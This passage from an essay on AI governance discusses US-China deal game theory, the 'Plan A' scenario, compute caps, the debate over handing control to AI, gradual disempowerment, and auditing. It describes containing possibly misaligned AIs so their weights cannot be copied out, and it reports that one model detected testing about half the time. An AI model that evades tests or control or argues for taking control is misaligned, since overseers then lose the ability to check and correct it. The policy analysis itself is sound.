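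A slower pace could also delay medicines and other benefits. Amodei takes this seriously, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, agrees in *Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional) that people must stay in control of how AI develops. But he worries that fear of recursive self-improvement will make any use of AI to improve AI look sinister, and that governments will ignore the harm that limits could do to growth, security and medicine.

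His concern applies more to bans and paused releases than to a waiting period. During the wait, a hospital or a drug company could still use the new model, and only the model's work on a successor would stop. Patients would lose a month or two of whatever benefits the successor could bring, and this loss would grow with each generation. But much of drug development consists of trials that take years however good the model is.

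Other critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can build it safely, or of how Anthropic would notice if that belief was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show whether enforcement is the main obstacle, in which case better ways of verifying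 an agreement could change Amodei's mind, or whether he would oppose a pause even under a perfectly enforceable treaty.

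## International plans with several stages

A strict American law on AI would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Suppose AI in both countries will soon be able to improve itself, and each government can either wait for safety research to catch up or go ahead at once. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China waits | China goes ahead |
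|---|---|---|
| **US waits** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **US goes ahead** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries would rather wait together, which gives each of them 6, than race, which gives each of them 2. But if China waits, the United States can get 8 by going ahead. If China goes ahead, the United States gets 2 by going ahead too, and 0, the worst result in the table, by keeping the gate alone. Going ahead is therefore better for the United States whatever China does. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race.

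Inspections can change this. Suppose both countries promise to wait, and each has a chance *q* of catching the other cheating in time to respond. If it does, the deal ends and both race. On average, a country that cheats while the other waits gets

*8 × (1 − q) + 2 × q*

which is less than 6 whenever *q* is above one third. If *q* is 80%, the table becomes:

| | China waits | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
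| **US waits** | 6, 6 | 1.6, 3.2 |
| **US cheats** | 3.2, 1.6 | 2, 2 |

If a country expects the other to wait, it now does better by waiting too. If it expects the other to cheat, it still does better by cheating, which is worth 2 to it, while waiting is worth 1.6. Both sides therefore need some confidence in each other at the start. Inspections also have to be better when the prize is larger. If a government thought a secret superintelligence would be worth 50, because nobody could ever challenge it again, *q* would have to be above about 92%.

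### The stages of Plan A

The most detailed plan for reaching such a deal is *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a recommendation written as a story in which the American government makes good decisions throughout, while other governments act as the authors think they really would. In the story, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

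| Stage | What must be true first |
|---|---|
| The US and China make a deal, 2029 | Both governments fear a race more than they dislike the restrictions |
| Chips move to inspected data centres | Officials can find nearly all the chips, and the monitoring devices work |
| AI grows to the level of top human experts, by about 2035 | Each country can see how the other trains its models, and regulators accept each new method as safe |
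| Development pauses at that level | The data centres can contain AI even if some of it is misaligned |
| Superintelligence, 2040 | Researchers have a method of alignment that they can show will work on superintelligence |

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, describes a plan whose authors expect AI to dominate the 2028 US presidential election because its importance will be obvious by then. In the plan, the new president offers China a deal. Each country declares its computing power, and while the two governments negotiate, developers everywhere stop training new models but may keep running existing ones.

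Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, estimates that officials could find 98.5% of the chips. Most existing chips are in data centres that need whole power plants to run, and sales records would lead officials to many of the others. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, and the American or Chinese government could put pressure on all of them. The two governments would tell them to supply only licensed customers.

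Each country would then move its chips to licensed data centres that the other could inspect. Engineers would need a year or two to get the monitoring devices ready. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That is a small cost if the devices work, but nobody has yet tested them against a government determined to fool them.

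The missing 1.5% could supply a secret project. The authors calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to become dangerous. A reply under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says it would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal, and AI Futures Project puts the secret project's chance of victory below 10%. One reader noted that AI chips tend to fail after about five years, so a secret project would also have to smuggle in replacements. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

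Training resumes in the early 2030s under a limit on how capable models can be, which both countries raise at the same rate. Companies still compete for customers but have to publish their training methods. This makes dangerous methods easier to notice and secret discoveries less valuable. They don't publish the models' weights, because a hidden project could use them.

Around 2035 the countries stop raising the limit. By then they have vast numbers of AIs as capable as the best human experts, and many of these AIs work on alignment. Because the AIs may not be trustworthy, operators keep them in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely. If researchers solve it, governments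 hand some of their powers to AI around 2040 and let it develop further.

The authors give something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%, so the chance that the world both follows the plan and avoids catastrophe is only about 4% to 17%. These are personal judgements, but they show that the authors recommend Plan A because they think the alternatives are worse.

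### The risk of going too slowly

The plan does not call for waiting as long as possible, mainly because its authors expect any deal to end. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal little more than two years after it took effect. A deal with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 57% chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040, a 28% chance of lasting 25 years and an 8% chance of lasting 50.

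A longer delay would also give a secret project more time. Chips and software would keep improving until ordinary university laboratories could train dangerous models, and inspectors could not watch them all. Meanwhile, people would still face dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Moving forward has its own danger if the deal then collapses. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the researcher Tom Davidson points out that Plan A holds back software from about 2030 while the number of chips keeps growing. He calculates that computing power would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. After *k* tenfold increases, it would be faster by a factor of

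*5ᵏ*

In 2033, *k* would be 2 and the factor would be 25, so a year's progress would take about two weeks. In 2040, *k* would be 4 and the factor would be 625, so the same progress would take 14 hours.

Plan A therefore makes the new computers easy to destroy. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the United States building its new data centres in Mongolia and China building its own in Canada, where each rival could quickly reach the other's. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted permission from the rival. Plan A calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

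Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Both countries would have some older chips in storage, but the United States would have far more of them. Destroying the data centres would therefore increase the American advantage in computing power from less than twofold to tenfold, which would hurt China's own chances. Deterrence depends on both detection and response. If China had a 90% chance of detecting American cheating but only a 30% chance of responding effectively, *q* would be 27%, which is too low to deter cheating in the first example.

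One remedy he suggests is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a single false alarm could wreck both economies. In the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic who wrote the post adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether dangerous AI development had begun.

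Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could add chips later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already bought. This is close to Collingridge's advice to make decisions that people can easily correct. The approach has two drawbacks: software is easier to steal than a data centre, and large models reasoning in readable English are probably easier to monitor than smaller ones reasoning in numbers. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but his argument for starting with the more reversible one seems sound as long as governments can keep the software secret.

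### Two plans based on computing power

Two proposals from 2025 set their main limits on computation. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted an international agreement led by the United States and China. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed the other in *Keep the Future Human*.

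| | Plan A | MIRI's draft | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | All new training at first, then anything above a shared limit | Large training runs, and research that could lead to superintelligence | Superintelligence, and AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once |
| Limit | Ability, raised in steps to the level of top human experts | 10²⁴ operations to train a model | 10²⁷ operations to train a model, and 10²⁰ a second to run it |
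| How people check | Traced chips, inspected data centres and published research | Tracked chips and monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Registered computing power, and chips that need permission to run |
| When work resumes | After negotiations, then step by step; superintelligence needs proof of alignment | When people can develop superintelligence safely | When countries agree to lift the limit |

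Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. Aguirre's limit is about fifty times that amount, and MIRI's is about a twentieth of it. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing AI applications, but nobody could train another model on GPT-4's scale.

Inspectors can check computation more easily than ability, because they can count chips and hours. But a fixed limit on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the computation needed to reach the same ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today will need fewer than 10²⁴ in a little over six years. This helps explain why MIRI would also restrict research.

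MIRI's condition for resuming is the vaguest. Two governments could disagree for decades about whether superintelligence had become safe to build, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty disagree about progress on disarmament. The MIRI team accepts that its agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, create some opportunities for authoritarian rule and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, but it considers racing more dangerous.

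### Whether the two governments would agree

Plan A relies on China fearing that it will lose. *Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this, because the American lead in AI is perhaps eight months and China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident Chinese government might see no need for the plan's intrusive inspections. Kokotajlo concedes that a stronger position would give China less reason to sign, but says it would give America more, since the country falling behind has more to gain from a deal. The two effects would not necessarily cancel out, because if each government believes it is about to win, neither will want to stop.

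Davidson worries instead that China would gain too much. Plan A would give it published algorithms and a larger share of the world's chips, so it would be better placed to win if the deal failed. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow both. If he is right, waiting alone would harm the United States less than it does in the first payoff table, where it was the worst choice.

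Plan A also doesn't say who decides whether a new method is safe, so its stages are not quite gates. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators approve, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without rules for settling such disputes. With only two equal parties, every disagreement is a tie, so if the limit stayed in place until both agreed to lift it, either country could keep it there forever.

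Kokotajlo replies that he would welcome a better procedure and that even the loose version improves on the present situation. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares the plan to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly without trusting each other. But those officials had a common enemy that both could see, and the danger from AI is much easier to dispute.

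Officials would also have to make many smaller decisions. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an American regulator with 200 staff trying to judge a vague Indian research paper while handling complaints about biased models and data centres that harm fish. In this scenario, other companies copy the paper's method before anyone acts. The commenter doubts that such a system could do more than halve the pace of algorithmic progress, and would trust governments more to control chips, which are physical objects.

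### Small computers and powerful states

Another reader fears that someone will discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware. Inspecting giant data centres would then achieve little, and Plan A's requirement to publish research could spread the discovery. This reader wants legal limits on sharing such knowledge. Kokotajlo is open to stricter rules if they have enough political support, but warns that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, the danger is smaller, but a single discovery that didn't depend on it might be enough to cause the problem. Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, has accepted that slowing progress in algorithms would depend mostly on regulation, and not just on openness.

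Keeping efficient algorithms secret would create a different problem if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories. Both governments would learn of the algorithms, and each could run them without the other knowing. Because neither publication nor secrecy solves the problem, a deal based on chips is likely to become less reliable over time.

The monitoring could also give governments too much power. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that officials would have physical access to most of what people ask AI to do, in a world that uses AI for nearly everything. Plan A would allow up to 100,000 H100-equivalent chips to serve consumers without keeping any record of their requests, and up to 100 billion to run without that protection. If both limits were reached, there would be one fully private chip for every million unprotected ones. Kokotajlo says the plan would still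 work with a much larger private share, and that other plans would put AI in fewer hands. A larger share would answer the complaint about the ratio, but a government that already has access could drop the privacy rules later.

### Longer and shorter delays

Plan A would postpone the benefits of superintelligence by ten years, but it still forecasts rapid change during that time, including economic growth of about 85% in 2032–33. By 2036–37, in this forecast, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a payment called the citizens' dividend supports the rest. If growth turned out much lower, the government would have less money to distribute and voters would have less reason to keep supporting the deal.

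Some critics want to wait longer. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers, but thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop completely. The authors call a complete stop Plan S, and say it would be better if a deal could last and if more capable AI did little to help safety research.

One commenter on the announcement proposes destroying the factories and machines that make advanced chips. Rebuilding them might take 10 to 20 years, long enough to revive a failed deal. The authors reply that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be far more dangerous if nobody else had many. The commenter thinks spies would probably discover such a project and that other countries would bomb it. Both arguments depend on how well governments can find hidden chips, which is one of the most uncertain parts of Plan A.

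Shorter delays would require less cooperation. The United States could sabotage foreign projects to gain time, or use its lead to do safety work before continuing. Neither needs China's consent, but if the lead is only eight months, it allows at most eight months of safety work, and sabotage could start the conflict that a deal is supposed to prevent. The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejects the premise that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. thezvi, who expects it soon, agrees that people who do not should oppose Plan A, because they would be making large sacrifices to prevent something they do not expect.

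### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have agreed to talk about AI, which is far short of any of these plans. In September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. Trump said the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

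The incident channel could still be useful, because a government could use it to explain an accident before its rival mistook the accident for an attack. In the dialogue, the two sides could also discuss declaring large data centres, the first practical step in Plan A, without either accepting a limit on AI.

Britain has proposed a compact through the G20, a group of major economies that Britain is due to chair in 2027. Its members include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, where the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that the most advanced chip factories need. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the best AI chips, is not a member. G20 declarations are political promises without legal force, so a compact might lead more countries to report incidents or declare their data centres, but inspectors would need a separate agreement to enter those centres.

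## Who decides, and what keeps people in control

Companies and governments often call their plans for AI human-centred, and they can mean three things by it. People might keep the final say over what happens, share the benefits, or take part in the decisions. A checkpoint can achieve one of these without the others:

| Checkpoint | Do people keep the final say? | Do they share the benefits? | Do they take part? |
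|---|---|---|---|
| A president personally approves every new frontier model | One person does | Not necessarily | No |
| An AI system decides when to release its successors, and every citizen gets an equal share of the profits | No | Yes | No |
| A company consults 1,000 citizens before each release, then does as it likes | The company's managers do | Not necessarily | Yes |

In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his *New York Times* essay, Klein imagines offering Americans a trade like the one in the second row. Pressing a button would make them richer than ever, but China would become far more powerful than the United States and they could never take back control. He thinks many people in the AI industry hope for a more extreme version, with AI in China's place. Sharing the money does not give people control. Plan A's citizens' dividend,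 for example, would support people without giving them a vote on AI.

### The dispute over handing control to AI

In October 2026, Dean Ball of OpenAI told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which machines run companies and governments. He called this the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "people share the intuition that it is inevitable", though they may not think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man who shares this intuition and builds AI at a large company. He did not want AI to rule people, but said that once superintelligence exists, "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go".

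The argument became public on 25 November. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said some Anthropic employees thought people should, in many cases, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces, writing that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He compared it to autocracy, which he said people should reject even if it made better decisions. He has mixed views on letting AI do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

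Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that governing people and doing their work are getting harder to separate. Amodei told an interviewer in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". A hospital that lets AI decide which patient gets the last intensive-care bed has automated a task, but it has also let AI choose between two people's claims to it.

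Sam Altman said earlier in November, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Amodei replied that their companies automate tasks as much as his does. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang did not offer to slow Meta down or ask the government to intervene.

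Scott Alexander defends handing control to AI in *Against Against Handover*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He finds it plausible that trustworthy AI in positions of control could serve people's interests, a view called *handoverism*, but he rejects *successionism*, the view that AI should replace people whatever happens to them. He argues that a government is a service provider, and that if robots could provide order and fair redistribution better than politicians, people should let them, as they would let robots collect the rubbish.

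That comparison seems weak, because people agree on what a rubbish collector is for, whereas legislators spend much of their time deciding what a government is for. His argument about tyranny is better. A would-be dictator today needs soldiers to obey and workers to turn up. If AI replaces both, a few people who control the AI could seize power permanently. An AI that refused to serve any tyrant might be safer than one that obeyed whoever controlled it. Amodei's comparison with autocracy does not address this, because Alexander argues that democracy may not survive if people keep direct control of such machines. But Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and a mistake about that would be as permanent as the dictatorship the AI was supposed to prevent.

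People who oppose a handover have struggled to describe a stable alternative. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to stay in charge by using AI to monitor AI and keeping trustworthy systems ahead of untrustworthy ones. thezvi points out that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce, and concludes that every alternative except not building superintelligence is at least as bad. Fithian similarly proposes that developers stop training new frontier models now and that a deal be negotiated with China, but this would be stable only as long as the deal lasted. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with the departing researcher and said the company had no plan yet.

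### A limit relative to people

OpenAI proposed its own alternative on 30 November. Its first principle is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety, security and alignment methods improve, and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

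The principle depends on how someone measures people. Imagine a scale on which an unaided person scores 100, and a rule that lets AI score up to twice as much as a person. AI could then reach 200. But people use AI, and OpenAI's statement leaves open whether abilities they have only with its help would count. Suppose they do, and each point of AI ability adds half a point to a person's score. If AI scores *A*, the rule becomes

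*A ≤ 2 × (100 + 0.5A) = 200 + A*

which is true whatever *A* is, so the rule would never stop anything. Counting only unaided people avoids this problem, but their abilities grow slowly, so nearly all of the increase would have to come from better safeguards. Someone would then have to judge whether the safeguards had really improved.

OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, does not help compare AI with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people predicted the next token worse than even fairly small models did. By that test, AI overtook people years ago, when it was still much worse than them at most work. Perplexity can show how far one model is ahead of another, but a limit relative to people would need tests that both people and AI can take, such as finishing a project or persuading a jury. OpenAI says society must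 decide how far AI should exceed people, but doesn't say how it would do so.

### Losing control a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without an AI rebelling and without anyone deciding to give control up, though much of the handover dispute assumes that someone will make that decision one way or the other. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less need to keep people satisfied. The losses also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and people without wages have less power to object.

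In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball describes the economic part. If a company's AI systems negotiate, invest and manufacture better than people do, human managers only slow it down. Its owners then have a strong reason to stop interfering, and competition pushes other owners to do the same.

Checkpoints designed for sudden jumps could miss this. Suppose people make all of a city's decisions today, and every year they hand a tenth of the remaining ones to AI because it is quicker and cheaper. After *n* years people still make

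*0.9ⁿ*

of the decisions, which is 35% after ten years and 12% after twenty. A gate that required a public vote before the city handed over more than 15% in one year would never apply. Sahm's unemployment trigger would miss a slow rise for the same reason. The city could instead compare each year with a fixed starting point and hold a vote once it had handed over a quarter of its decisions, which would happen in the third year.

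Counting decisions is crude, since one decision about the police may matter more than a thousand about parking. A government could watch several other measures:

| Measure | What might be a warning | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wages as a share of national income | A fall lasting several years | People who live on dividends but still vote |
| Taxes on ordinary people as a share of government revenue | A government that could manage without them | Influence that does not come from money |
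| Errors that staff catch in AI decisions | A falling share | Decisions that are accurate but serve the wrong aim |
| How often policy follows majority opinion | A growing gap | AI that has changed the majority's opinion |

The share of revenue matters because governments that depend on oil money often seem to answer less to their citizens, although researchers dispute how strong this effect is. An organisation could measure how well its staff catch errors by planting some. If staff at a benefits office overturn 1% of an AI system's decisions, the system may be very good or the staff may have stopped reading the decisions. If managers insert 100 wrong decisions and staff catch only 20, the office has little human control left. thezvi notes that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, wants the government to collect reports on how much of AI development is automated.

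These measures cannot show that a change is bad. People may be glad to stop filling in forms, and they have handed tasks to machines for centuries. It matters more whether they could take the tasks back. An office that could still run without its AI system has only delegated the work, but it becomes dependent on the system once it dismisses everyone who knows how to do that work.

### Asking the public

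People can also lose influence because nobody asks them. In a *citizens' assembly*, organisers choose people by lottery, give them time and evidence, and ask for recommendations. Ireland set one up in 2016, with 99 members of the public and a judge as chair, partly to consider the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. Members spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women affected by the ban. 87% voted against keeping the ban as it was, and 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban, though many politicians had thought the assembly's recommendations went further than the public would accept.

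Iceland involved citizens in writing a new constitution, but parliament never adopted their draft. In 2010, after the country's banks collapsed, about 950 randomly chosen people spent a day discussing what the constitution should contain. A council of 25 citizens then wrote a draft in four months, and in 2012 two thirds of voters said parliament should use it as the basis for a constitution. An amendment there needs the approval of two successive parliaments with an election between them, so opponents could block the draft by waiting.

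Ireland and Iceland both consulted citizens carefully and held a referendum. Ireland's vote was binding, but Iceland's was advisory and left the decision to the politicians whose power the draft constitution would have changed.

The same problem affects public discussions of AI. In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online forum on AI agents, with companies including Meta and Microsoft taking part. About 500 people in the United States and India discussed agents in small groups, questioned experts, and answered survey questions before and after. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and more cautious about using them for medicine and money, though more open to those uses if people kept control. These findings are useful to designers, but the companies did not have to follow them.

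Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes the same complaint about an exercise in which around 1,000 Americans helped revise the principles that guide Anthropic's Claude. It calls the exercise "market research" and objects that companies ask people how they would adjust AI but not whether to build it. Amodei has said that representative governments might one day help write Claude's principles, but that legislation is too slow for this now.

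He has a point about speed. Ireland took 19 months from the assembly's first meeting to the referendum. If AI's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 27-fold in that time. An assembly is therefore too slow to judge individual models, but it could decide in advance which powers people are unwilling to give up, and an official could apply that decision to each model.

Elections are the usual way to take part in these decisions, and voters' views on AI are unusually clear. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is too slow. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in November. But President Trump can still veto a bill. Even if every Democrat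 voted to override him, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

### Who should do the checking

Whatever the public decides, someone has to check that companies comply. A company knows its own models best, but it loses customers and investors if it stops work on them. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that every frontier company underinvests in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". Tests of the models may also be unreliable. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that GPT-6 Astra could detect around half the time that it was being tested.

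| Who checks | What they can see | Can they stop work? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything | Yes | It pays for its own caution |
| Evaluators placed inside it | Nearly as much as employees, if the company agrees | Usually not | The company may restrict what they publish |
| Licensed auditors | Whatever the law requires | Only by refusing approval, if the law makes approval necessary | The company may choose and pay them |
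| A state agency | Whatever the law requires | Yes, if the law says so | Political pressure and a shortage of experts |

Outsiders can improve an assessment even when they agree with its conclusion, because a company that reaches the right answer by a bad method may get the next one wrong. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods in one of Anthropic's risk reports but still thought the risk was low.

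Illinois's SB 315 relies on independent audits. A state that licenses auditors can revoke the license of any who lie, but who pays them also matters. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy on 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, all of which had to pay for pollution audits. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. Pollution is easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI model, but a government could already choose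 and pay AI auditors in the same way.

Companies agreed to much less in the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It could still be useful if the auditors published their findings, because a company would then have to explain why it had ignored a bad report.

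### The power to stop

Companies have reason to influence anyone who can stop their work. Regulators depend on companies for information and may hope to work for them later, so over time they can start to serve the companies they are supposed to control, a problem known as *capture*. AI regulation is especially vulnerable because few people understand the technology. Christiano criticizes the industry's pace in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), but he also belongs to the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI and advises the US government's AI agency. He may do both jobs well, and a government that excluded everyone with such ties would have few experts left.

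Companies can also influence the rules before an agency exists. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, cites Politico's description of a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A model with a 5% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people would cause 500 deaths on average, but officials might be unable to show that the danger was imminent. thezvi adds that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill.

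A government with too much discretion is also dangerous. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models. Anthropic could not check users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company says it received about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, predicts that a federal AI department would refuse to approve models until their answers reflected opinions it liked. A law could reduce that risk by listing the dangers officials may consider, such as biological weapons and hacking, and excluding political opinions. Senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court.

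The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that Ball's remedy, which might include limiting knowledge of AI to a trusted few, could create a monopoly. Alexander's argument about tyranny also applies, because an agency that stops everyone's AI except its own government's would make a coup easier.

Splitting the authority between two bodies protects against some abuses but makes others more likely. Suppose each body wrongly stops 10% of safe models and wrongly allows 10% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either can stop a model alone, together they will stop

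*1 − 0.9² = 19%*

of safe models and allow only 1% of dangerous ones. If both must agree to stop a model, the figures are reversed. People who mainly fear a catastrophe should want the first rule, and people who mainly fear an overbearing government should want the second. Neither rule works as well if the same company, or the same president, has influence over both bodies, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.
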